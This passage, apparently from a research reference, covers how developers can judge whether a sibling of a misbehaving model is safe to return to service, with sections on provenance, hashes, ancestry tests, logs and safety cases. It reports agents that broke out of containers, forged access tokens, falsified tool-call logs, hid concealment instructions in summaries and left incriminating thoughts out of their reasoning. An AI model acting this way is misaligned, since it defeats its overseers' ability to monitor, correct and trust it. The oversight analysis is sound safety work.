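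Later work suggests that a shared base strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students of teachers biased toward a chosen animal with control students of unbiased teachers. When teacher and student started as the same small model, 97 percent of the students favored the animal more than any control did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase in that group was still 61 points, so a different base makes strong transfer unlikely but not impossible. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report hidden traits that passed between model families and survived 11 defenses applied to the data, even when the defender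 knew exactly how the poisoning worked.

Sibling models often share a base model, and traits transfer most strongly between models that do. Developers also train models on earlier models' outputs, and Redwood Research worries that this will make flaws hard to remove from later generations. If a sibling was trained on the incident model's outputs, a developer can't clear the sibling by showing that those outputs contained no misconduct.

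A student model may learn misalignment from a faulty teacher without training on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher only scores each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's text. A reviewer of the data would see only the student's words. The training record therefore has to list every model that served as a teacher and the files it produced. OpenAI now plans to evaluate the alignment of internal models that it uses as teachers.

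### Tracing a behavior back to its data

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a model's behavior. The most direct way is to remove the suspected examples, retrain from an earlier checkpoint, and see whether the behavior returns. OpenAI did something similar when it investigated the grading mistake. It reran GPT-5.4 Instant's training and found no change in its measure of how well monitors could read the model. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

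For IM1, the equivalent would be to repeat part of the reinforcement learning with the exploitable tasks repaired or removed. If probing still rose, investigators would have found the wrong cause or only part of the right one. They would need several repeats, since a model might by chance not discover an exploit in any one run. A developer might be able to afford this for a few weeks of reinforcement learning, but no developer could retrain a large base model once for every group of documents it wanted to check.

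It takes less compute to calculate how a set of examples would push a model during training than to run the training. Hadley and Gultepe tried this on lists of numbers from teacher models they had biased by altering the activations. On average, the direction of the calculated push correlated with the teacher's bias, but the model's activations on the same lists did not. This is promising for audits, but the researchers knew which bias to look for. They also used models of about 2 and 8 billion parameters and 30,000 lists per teacher, far less data than the hundreds of billions of tokens in even a modest pretraining collection.

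If investigators of a suspect model had already compared the incident model's activations with those of its base, they might also have a direction to look for. They could then check which of a sibling's training sets shift its activations in that direction. Nobody has shown that this works for a fault as diffuse as persistence in getting round obstacles. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even correctly tracing a behavior to training data might not explain much, because it can be unclear why the data produced the behavior. Without knowing why, investigators could check siblings' training data for the same files but not for other data with the same effect.

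Some faults may not come from bad examples in the training data. OpenAI said it was already correctly penalizing the conduct that led to the September pause, so a reviewer searching the record for cases where such conduct was rewarded might have found none. A review can identify a likely cause and show which sibling models were exposed to it, but finding nothing wrong doesn't establish that a model lacks the disposition to misbehave. Even positive findings are reliable only if the reviewed files are the ones the developer actually used.

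## What provenance checks can show

A review of training files is only useful if the files belong to the suspect model and nobody has changed them. Provenance checks are meant to establish this, along with the model's wider history. After an incident, investigators need to know:

- whether a file is the model it is supposed to be
- which models it descends from
- what else it shared with the incident model, such as data, tasks or graders
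- whether the incident model could have altered its weights, training data, tests or logs

### Hashes and signatures

It is easy to check whether a model file has changed if its hash was recorded earlier. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a developer records the hash of each checkpoint when saving it, an investigator can recompute the hash months later and compare the two.

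Anyone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it. Digital signatures address this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The July 2026 break-in showed why a file's name is a poor substitute for its hash. Starting on July 9, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the software package service, to store their own software image under a trusted image's name. Systems that later requested the trusted image could have received the agents' image instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. A system that requested the trusted image by its hash and checked the hash on arrival would have rejected the substitute.

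Signatures are reliable only if the signing key stays secret. On July 13, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' access tokens, and forged tokens that the service accepted. In June they had managed without the key, because a flaw made Artifactory return a token with a valid signature when they submitted one with an invalid signature. A developer should therefore keep the key that signs its model weights on a system that no agent can reach.

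A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, but the model may already have been faulty by then. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as saving the same weights at lower numerical precision. Hashes also can't show ancestry, since two checkpoints saved a minute apart have hashes as different as those of unrelated models.

### Tests of shared ancestry

A developer should know from its own records which models descend from which. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's word unless they can compare the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this.

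A network's weights start as random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, and rearranging them together with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. If two models started from separate random numbers, the twelfth unit in one has no reason to resemble the twelfth unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two units usually still resemble each other, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights without rearranging the units. The test uses this as follows:

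1. In each layer, pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with first matched to first, second to second, and so on.
3. Calculate the probability that a random pairing would follow the order at least that closely. This is the p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

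Zhu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models for shared ancestry. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. The test linked Llemma to its ancestor Llama 2 even after another 750 billion tokens of training. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but their outputs differed more than those of two independently trained models.

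The tester sets the false alarm rate by choosing a cutoff, and with a cutoff of 0.01 the test wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a hundred. The miss rate is less certain. The test found all 69 related pairs, which by the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound is optimistic because many of the pairs share the same few base models.

Somebody who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could shuffle its units, which defeats this test without affecting the output. An incident model that had copied its own weights might do the same to disguise the copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to rearrange both sets in the same way to leave the output unchanged. The test pairs the units once using each set and checks whether the two pairings agree.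 It has no mathematical guarantee, but it showed no sign of excess false alarms on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It still recognized related models after the researchers had replaced individual layers and retrained those layers from scratch.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models made by standard kinds of customization stay measurably closer to their parent than to unrelated models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that lists a target model's relatives. It repeatedly adds a candidate that resembles the target more than expected, until no remaining candidate does. The list has at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, of containing every true relative among the candidates. This is close to what a developer needs after an incident, but the procedure can list only the candidates it is given.

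These checks test whether models are related through their weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. When they trained two models on one dataset from different starting weights, their tests found no relationship, as intended. For a suspect model, such a result could be badly misleading, because a coding agent that learned to break rules from the same tasks as the incident model, but on a different base, would look unrelated. A shared base is still worth knowing about, partly because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share one.

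### Proofs of training data

Investigators need the developer's records to find out whether two models shared data or tasks, and a developer that wants its model back has a reason to present favorable ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a proof of training data, a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that certain data produced a given set of weights.

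*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an earlier scheme, proof of learning, in which a verifier repeats parts of the training. The developer hands over a series of checkpoints, a record of the data used between them, and details such as the state of the training algorithm. The verifier trains one checkpoint on the stated data, compares the result with the next checkpoint, and rejects the proof if the two differ too much.

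Checking every stage would mean repeating the whole training run, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose a developer has concealed a bad dataset that it used in 5 of 1,000 stages. A verifier who repeats 50 stages at random has only about a 23 percent chance of picking any of the five. After an incident, the verifier would do better to choose the stages deliberately. For IM1, the main model in the July break-in, the sample should include stages from the weeks when the agents' message board was open.

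Choi and colleagues added a check based on a model's tendency to fit data unusually well just after training on it. A verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data the developer claims to have just used. They also had the developer commit to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This should make it harder to plant undetectable backdoors that rely on tampering with those choices, provided the developer can't pick a convenient seed. In experiments, their procedures detected a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on proof of learning.

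Reinforcement learning is harder to verify this way, because the training data includes the model's own rollouts and the rewards they earned. Repeating a stage could confirm that those rollouts and rewards led to the next checkpoint, but not that the rewards were correct. Developers may also be reluctant to show outsiders their intermediate weights. A developer that didn't save the checkpoints and data records during training can't produce a proof after an incident.

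### Where suspicion should stop

After the July break-in, OpenAI used lineage to decide which models to withdraw, and withdrew IM1, the rest of its family and the models derived from it. It overlooked one checkpoint from that family until July 29. The checkpoint had little traffic, and a search for active workloads can easily miss one like that.

OpenAI had announced IM1's deactivation the day before that discovery. The announcement was about IM1 itself, so the discovery doesn't contradict it. But the timing shows that a developer can announce a withdrawal before it has found all the related models.

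Ecologists' method for estimating how many animals they have missed could also be used for checkpoints. Two teams search for checkpoints separately. Suppose one finds 30 and the other finds 20, with 15 in common. The second team found half of the first team's checkpoints, so it probably found about half of all the checkpoints, which suggests a total of 40. Together the teams have found 35, so about five are still missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because a checkpoint that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other. It would be better to have the training software register every checkpoint and its parent automatically.

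Even a complete list of descendants may leave out models that share the fault. OpenAI began the training runs for IM1 and several other research models in May and June, but according to its technical report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. This suggests an earlier model was already using the service in unintended ways. One file is weak evidence of a disposition, since agents sometimes wrote files just to test a system, but it is still a reason to check earlier models and the tasks they shared with IM1.

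After the September breach, OpenAI planned a new training run instead of resuming the old one, which treats the old run as the source of the fault. Starting again is safer than continuing from weights that have already shown the behavior. But if the new model starts from the same base and trains on the same tasks, it could learn the same habit, especially since OpenAI said the old run had been penalizing the behavior correctly. The new model should therefore have to pass its own tests.

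OpenAI has also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of Astra, but plans to train its base model further. Reusing the base makes sense if the problem came from post-training, but if it was already in the base, new post-training might only hide it. OpenAI could test this by giving the suspect base different post-training and applying the original post-training to another base. If the fault appears in every model built on the suspect base, OpenAI should stop using that base. If it appears only with the original post-training, reusing the base is reasonable.

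### What the incident model could have touched

The incident model might have tampered with a sibling that was previously sound. On July 19, agents from Astra's relative gained administrator control of a research cluster. They also obtained access tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its cloud identities, and for the system that builds and tests software for the research environment. That access might have let them change code used to train or test other models.

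OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding removes an intruder's footholds, but it doesn't show whether files people had already copied elsewhere were intact. To check those files, investigators need hashes that predate the agents' access and that the agents could not change. In OpenAI's case, files are in doubt from June 26 at the latest, when agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory. The safest course is to recreate any test suite or training file from that period that investigators cannot verify.

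### Whether the logs are reliable

Much of the evidence about a suspect model is logs, and the agents in July tried to falsify theirs to fool an automated grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research studied the transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that would print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

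All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials like this one, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. But METR's automated search missed several known cases, and subtler falsification would have been harder to find.

Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited the logs, whereas METR describes false outputs that the logs correctly recorded. The difference matters because hashes can reveal that an entry was edited, but not that it was false when it was written. If each log entry contains the hash of the one before it, and the system keeps copying the latest hash to a machine that agents can't reach, anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain.

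To catch false entries, investigators need a second record from outside the agent's control, such as the network's own logs. METR did a broadly similar check when it randomly sampled 100 messages from the message board and looked for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant board activity. Some of their actions were still missing, partly because container resets had wiped them.

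METR saw no agent succeed in editing its transcript, but its review covered events only up to July 13. It couldn't rule out later edits, because agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems over the following week. OpenAI copied the message board's contents on July 20, after agents had gained that control.

The investigators also had to rely on a suspect model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze most of the material. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of Sol. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. This is a serious weakness if anyone uses the analysis to decide whether Sol should stay in service.

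Doubts about the logs also limit what behavioral tests can show. If there is a 2 percent chance that a model with the disposition could falsify the whole record of its tests, clean results can't give a likelihood ratio above 50, however many runs there are. The agents' reasoning text may be more reliable in this case than the record of their actions, since METR found that they didn't seem inclined to alter it.

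### How far a clean lineage moves the prior

Provenance mostly changes how suspicious investigators should be before they test a model. Suppose a model that shares the incident model's base has a 20 percent chance of having the disposition, as in the worked example, and an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance. If investigators think there is an even chance that a particular model shares the base, they should start with a 10.5 percent probability that it has the disposition.

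They then run an ancestry test that misses 4 percent of related models and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated ones. If the test finds a relationship, the probability of the disposition rises to about 20 percent. If it finds none, the probability falls to about 1.7 percent. When a wrong return is 10,000 times as bad as a right one is good, a test that finds no relationship reduces the likelihood ratio required of the remaining evidence from about 1,170 to about 180. A perfect ancestry test would reduce it only to 101, because there would still be a 1 percent chance that the model acquired the disposition by itself.

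The chance that an unrelated model has the disposition may be well above 1 percent for habits that common training methods encourage. METR notes that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards too, so a model doesn't need to be related to IM1 to develop the habit. If an unrelated model had a 10 percent chance of having the disposition, the same clean result on the ancestry test would lower the probability that the suspect model has it only from 15 percent to just over 10 percent.

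## How the four kinds of evidence combine

In the worked example, the sibling has a 20 percent chance of having the disposition after its provenance is taken into account. Behavioral tests, an inspection of the model's internals and a review of its training record have to lower that probability, and none of them is likely to lower it enough on its own.

### The worked example

Suppose clean results from the tests favor soundness by a factor of 5, from the internals by 4 and from the training record by 3. These figures are illustrative but in line with the earlier estimates. A factor of 5 is the most that clean tests can give if a model with the disposition has a 20 percent chance of recognizing them. The 4 for the internals is above the limit of 2.4 for the best tool in AuditBench, which seems fair when the incident has already shown investigators what to look for. The 3 for the training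 record is half the ratio for a sibling that was never exposed to the suspected cause, when investigators are 80 percent sure of that cause.

If the three results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 60. The odds that the sibling has the disposition fall from 0.25 to about 0.004, a probability of about 0.4 percent.

Independence here means that a faulty model that passes the tests is no more likely than other faulty models to show no sign of a fault on inspection or in its training record. This is hard to believe, because a disposition that appears only after hours of work alongside other agents could go undetected in a short test, leave little trace in activations recorded during short tasks, and show up in too few training rollouts for a reviewer to notice.

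Let c be the chance that a faulty sibling has a fault that all three investigations would miss. If the ratios multiply as before in the remaining cases, the chance that a faulty sibling looks clean throughout is

c + (1 − c)/60

If c is 5 percent, this comes to 6.6 percent. The combined likelihood ratio is then about 15, and the probability that the sibling has the disposition is about 1.6 percent.

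The decision rule allows a model's return only if the odds that it has the disposition are below B/L, where B is the benefit of returning a sound model and L is the expected loss from returning a faulty one. The table applies the rule to three possible returns.

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Full return (L is 10,000 times B) | Isolated network (L is 100 times B) | Tighter restriction (L is 50 times B) |
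|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three results are independent | 60 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 5% chance that all three miss the fault | 15 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A full return needs a ratio of 2,500, and the evidence falls far short of that in either case. On the isolated network, the decision depends on whether the investigators allow for shared errors. If a restriction halves the expected loss again without reducing the benefit, the sibling passes whether or not they do. The margin is small, though, because the sibling would fail if c were 6.5 percent.

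Stronger evidence of the same kinds would barely help. If each of the three ratios were ten times higher, their product would be 60,000, but the combined ratio would rise only from 15 to 20. Halving c instead would raise it to 24.

### Errors that the investigations share

Investigators may base all their evidence on one theory of the fault. Suppose they think IM1, the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, acted as it did because training had rewarded cheating. They design tests with tempting shortcuts, train a probe on rollouts that contain cheating, and search the training record for rewarded cheating. If the sibling's fault has another source, as the September model's apparently did, all three may find nothing. If the investigators are 80 percent sure of their theory and all the evidence depends on it, c is 20 percent and the combined ratio is below 5, which is too low for the sibling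 to return even under the tighter restriction. Giving some of the work to people who haven't heard the theory would help.

Relying on one team is also risky, because people who already trust one result may discount another. The auditors in the sandbagging game did this when they disregarded the probes' warnings about Cedar.

In November 2026 OpenAI took a step toward separate teams by signing agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine selected models, training data and flagged behavior, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze models' internals during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. These assignments cover three of the four kinds of evidence, leaving out provenance.

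The four teams still depend on what OpenAI lets them see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An omission from the material OpenAI hands over could mislead several teams at once, even if their methods differ.

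AI analysts can introduce a shared error too. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that their outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Even a model that nobody suspects has weaknesses, and the same weakness may affect all the results if one model grades the tests, interprets the activations and searches the training record. Investigators could use models from different developers for different parts of the work, and have people check a random sample from each.

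Errors can also spread between runs of a single test. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports OpenAI's view that messages between agents can undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. If the agents in 30,000 runs share notes in groups of 100, and all the agents in a group behave the same way, there are only 300 independent trials. By the rule of three, a clean result would then rule out only misbehavior rates above 1 percent of groups, rather than above 1 in 10,000 runs.

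The same problem can arise within a run. Long-running agents write summaries of their progress so they can continue with less text to read. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol included instructions in these summaries to conceal mistakes or misaligned behavior as the run continued. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training and 0.27 percent during Astra's. A grader who reads only the last part of such a run might therefore see nothing wrong.

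### Measuring and reducing the shared error

To estimate c, a developer could put models with planted faults through the whole investigation and count how many pass every part. If at least one part detects the fault in each of 59 such models, c is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the planted faults resemble real ones. Testing 59 models is feasible, since AuditBench had 56. But a ratio of 2,500 requires c to be below 0.04 percent, and showing that would take about 7,500 models. This approach could support a restricted return but probably not a full one.

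Another option is to use one kind of evidence to fix the main weakness in another. For example, switching off the activation patterns that help the sibling recognize a test might raise the maximum factor for clean tests from 5 to 50. Combined with the training record, that gives a factor of up to 150 before allowing for shared errors, compared with 60 when the inspection counts as a separate result. The inspectors shouldn't also count the inspection's original factor of 4 in full, because that would partly count the same evidence twice.

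Results can also conflict. Suppose the sibling's tests and training record are clean, but the inspection finds something ten times more likely in a faulty model than in a sound one. The probability of the disposition is then about 14 percent, too high for any of the returns in the table. Investigators should follow up the inspection finding before deciding, even though the other two results are clean.

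### What a safety case adds

A safety case should explain why clean results are enough and what would make them worthless, which a list of the results doesn't do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. An independent party then reviews the argument before it goes to the decision-maker.

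As an example for current AI systems, Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That argument won't work for a model that has just broken into another company's servers, and it may not work for an equally capable sibling. For more dangerous systems, they suggest arguing that the safeguards are effective or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. The safeguards argument supports a restricted return, while the other requires the developer to clear or repair the model.

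Their example defines unacceptable risk as an annual chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They don't claim that the sketch would be adequate in practice, but its limit shows how much the restrictions might have to reduce the risk. If the sibling has a 1.6 percent chance of having the disposition, a faulty sibling's annual chance of causing such an event would have to be below about 1 in 160,000.

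The next table sketches a safety case for returning the sibling to selected staff under the tighter restriction. Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters, because each, if true, would defeat the claim beside it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence describes the model that will return. | Nobody, including the incident model, altered the weights or records. | Hashes that predate the incident model's access; logs that match the network's own records | A file or log that investigators can't verify |
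| The odds of the disposition are below 0.02. | At least one investigation would probably have revealed a fault. | Tests with a positive control, inspection of internals, training record | A chance above about 6 percent that all three miss the fault |
| The expected loss from a faulty model is at most 50 times the benefit of a sound one. | The model can't reach the internet or other models' training, and staff can stop it in time. | Attacks on the network by a red team; the monitor's catch rate on replayed incidents; timed shutdowns | An escape route that the monitors miss |
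| These claims will remain true during the return. | Any relevant change ends the approval. | An expiry date; a log of new tools, permissions and training | A change that nobody recorded |

The fourth claim, which is easy to forget, sets a limit similar to one in Buhl and colleagues' example. Their example requires a new safety case after a year's worth of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, or after substantial further training. A suspect model would need a new case sooner if investigators learned something new about the incident.

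Apollo's assessment of OpenAI also has the structure of a safety case. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its four claims: training did not incentivize subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the fourth claim is false, the second and third become much weaker, because subversion might have occurred without anyone detecting it. This is a real possibility, since Astra tends to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning text.

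### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published guidelines for using safety cases in training on September 28, 2026, during its second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behavior.

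The guidelines cover technical safeguards, company procedures and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical safeguards include checking training data, keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and tracking how often models recognize tests. If a model recognized tests too often, the run would be blocked. This threshold would limit how much test recognition could weaken clean test results, but only when developers can detect the recognition.

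Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers' performance reviews should consider the safety case and the response to any incident. Developers should also be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. That would make it much easier to find siblings that had learned from an incident model.

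The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company, so they don't say when a suspect model could return to its users. On December 1, Greek media reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. That requirement wouldn't cover a model that became suspect because of an incident without any change in its capabilities.

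Some of the September guidelines are already in force. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every task a model performs as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that meeting them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted any attempted misconduct to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. A developer that records only successful escapes would lose much of the evidence it needs about a suspect model's disposition.

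### The danger of paper safety

Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The military and its contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, weakened by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

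A developer that wants its model back in service could easily make the same mistake. If its managers already believe the incident was a fluke, they may treat the safety case as a document to finish and ask only for evidence that supports it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, sees the problem as more one of culture than of missing rules. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

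Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize frontier AI safety cases from the perspective of safety engineering. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In aviation, a safety case develops along with the aircraft and continues until its retirement. Much AI work instead tries to justify a finished model at deployment. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

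They also object to cases that put evidence directly under a claim without an argument connecting them. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack has only evidence beneath it. The equivalent for a suspect model would be to claim that "the sibling is sound" and cite only 30,000 clean runs. The case would also need an argument that a faulty sibling would have failed those runs, which would draw on the positive control and address the chance that the sibling recognized the tests.

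Other critics object to safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues recount Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that safety engineers keep evaluating systems after release. The reply is convincing about how people should use safety cases, but it doesn't show that AI developers will use them that way. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

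The September pause offers some evidence both for and against safety cases. OpenAI's safety case failed to prevent the incident because it wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. But OpenAI had stated that assumption, so the breach showed that the reasoning for the run no longer held, and the company stopped the work. Haddon-Cave's criticism is a good reason to have somebody outside the project try to disprove each claim before a model returns to service, with enough time and authority to block the return.

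### Evidence for each level of service

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains access. The same progression makes sense for a suspect model, because evidence about containment can justify isolated research but becomes less useful as developers remove the containment.

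The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. It assumes a 20 percent prior and illustrative stakes, and each level also requires the evidence for the levels above it. With a combined ratio of 15, the sibling could qualify for the first two levels. To reach the last level, investigators would probably have to lower the prior first, for example by confirming the cause and showing that the sibling was never exposed to it. At a prior of 1 percent, the ratio needed falls from 2,500 to 101, although c would still have to be below 1 percent.

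| Level of service | L as a multiple of B | Ratio needed | Minimum evidence | Finding that should block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | 10 | 2.5 | Clean tests on the rebuilt incident; a capable red team that can't escape the isolated environment | A usable way out of the environment |
| Limited internal use | 50 | 12.5 | A positive control for the tests; clean internals and training record; verified files; a monitor tested on the incident | A genuine attempt to repeat the incident, even if it fails |
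| Selected outside users | 200 | 50 | A second set of tests from a separate team; an inspection method that identified the incident model blind; outside review | Good behavior that depends on recognizing the test |
| General release without tools | 1,000 | 250 | A cause confirmed by removing it and seeing the fault disappear; clean tests on unrelated tasks | Signs that the fault has spread beyond the original kind of task |
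| General release with tools | 10,000 | 2,500 | Strong evidence that the separate investigations would not all miss the same fault; a clean record in restricted service, long enough to include the incident's conditions | A plausible fault that every investigation could have missed |

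## Returning a system when the cause was never found

Investigators may do all of this work and still not know why the incident happened. The developer then has to decide whether to return the model to service anyway. Aviation authorities have made similar decisions about two passenger jets. In 1954 they let the de Havilland Comet fly again after engineers had modified everything they suspected, and another Comet broke up within weeks. In 2013 they let the Boeing 787 fly again after Boeing had enclosed its batteries so that the aircraft could survive a fire.

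### The Comet

The Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. On January 10, 1954, a British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and BOAC suspended its Comet flights. The *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955) describes how the flights came to resume.

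Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's technical standards for aircraft, listed possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces, severe gusts, faulty flying controls, metal fatigue in the wing, weak window panels and an engine fire. They thought an engine fire was the most likely. They then had the fleet modified to deal with these causes. One change put steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke, though there was no record of that happening.

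Engineers did not suspect fatigue in the Comet's pressurized cabin, because a test section had survived 18,000 pressure cycles and de Havilland expected an aircraft to make only about 10,000 flights. In March the Air Safety Board advised the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for the crash, but that engineers had done "everything humanly possible". It saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions". Comets resumed passenger flights on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

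The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research center, then put the cabin of a third Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. That aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin burst at the corner of a window, where fatigue had cracked the metal. An Italian fishing crew later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin that showed signs of fatigue beside another window. The inquiry concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba crash. It could give no definite answer for the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

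The earlier test was misleading because de Havilland had already pressurized the test section to twice the normal level, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration. This changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers. A developer would make a similar mistake if it tested one checkpoint of a suspect model and returned another to service.

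The Comets also returned to service while evidence was still coming in. By the end of August, searchers had recovered about 70 percent of the Elba aircraft by weight, far more than anyone had expected in March. Waiting for more wreckage might not have been enough to find the cause, since the similarity of the two crashes helped lead RAE to the cabin. But a developer should be wary of returning a model to service while investigators are still finding important evidence.

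### The Boeing 787

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The FAA (2013) told US operators to stop flying the 787 until they could show that the batteries were safe. AVweb's *FAA*, a news report from that April, puts the number of grounded jets at 50.

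Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened on two aircraft in under 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been less than 1 in 10,000. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, traces the estimate to about 14,000 industrial cells from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed.

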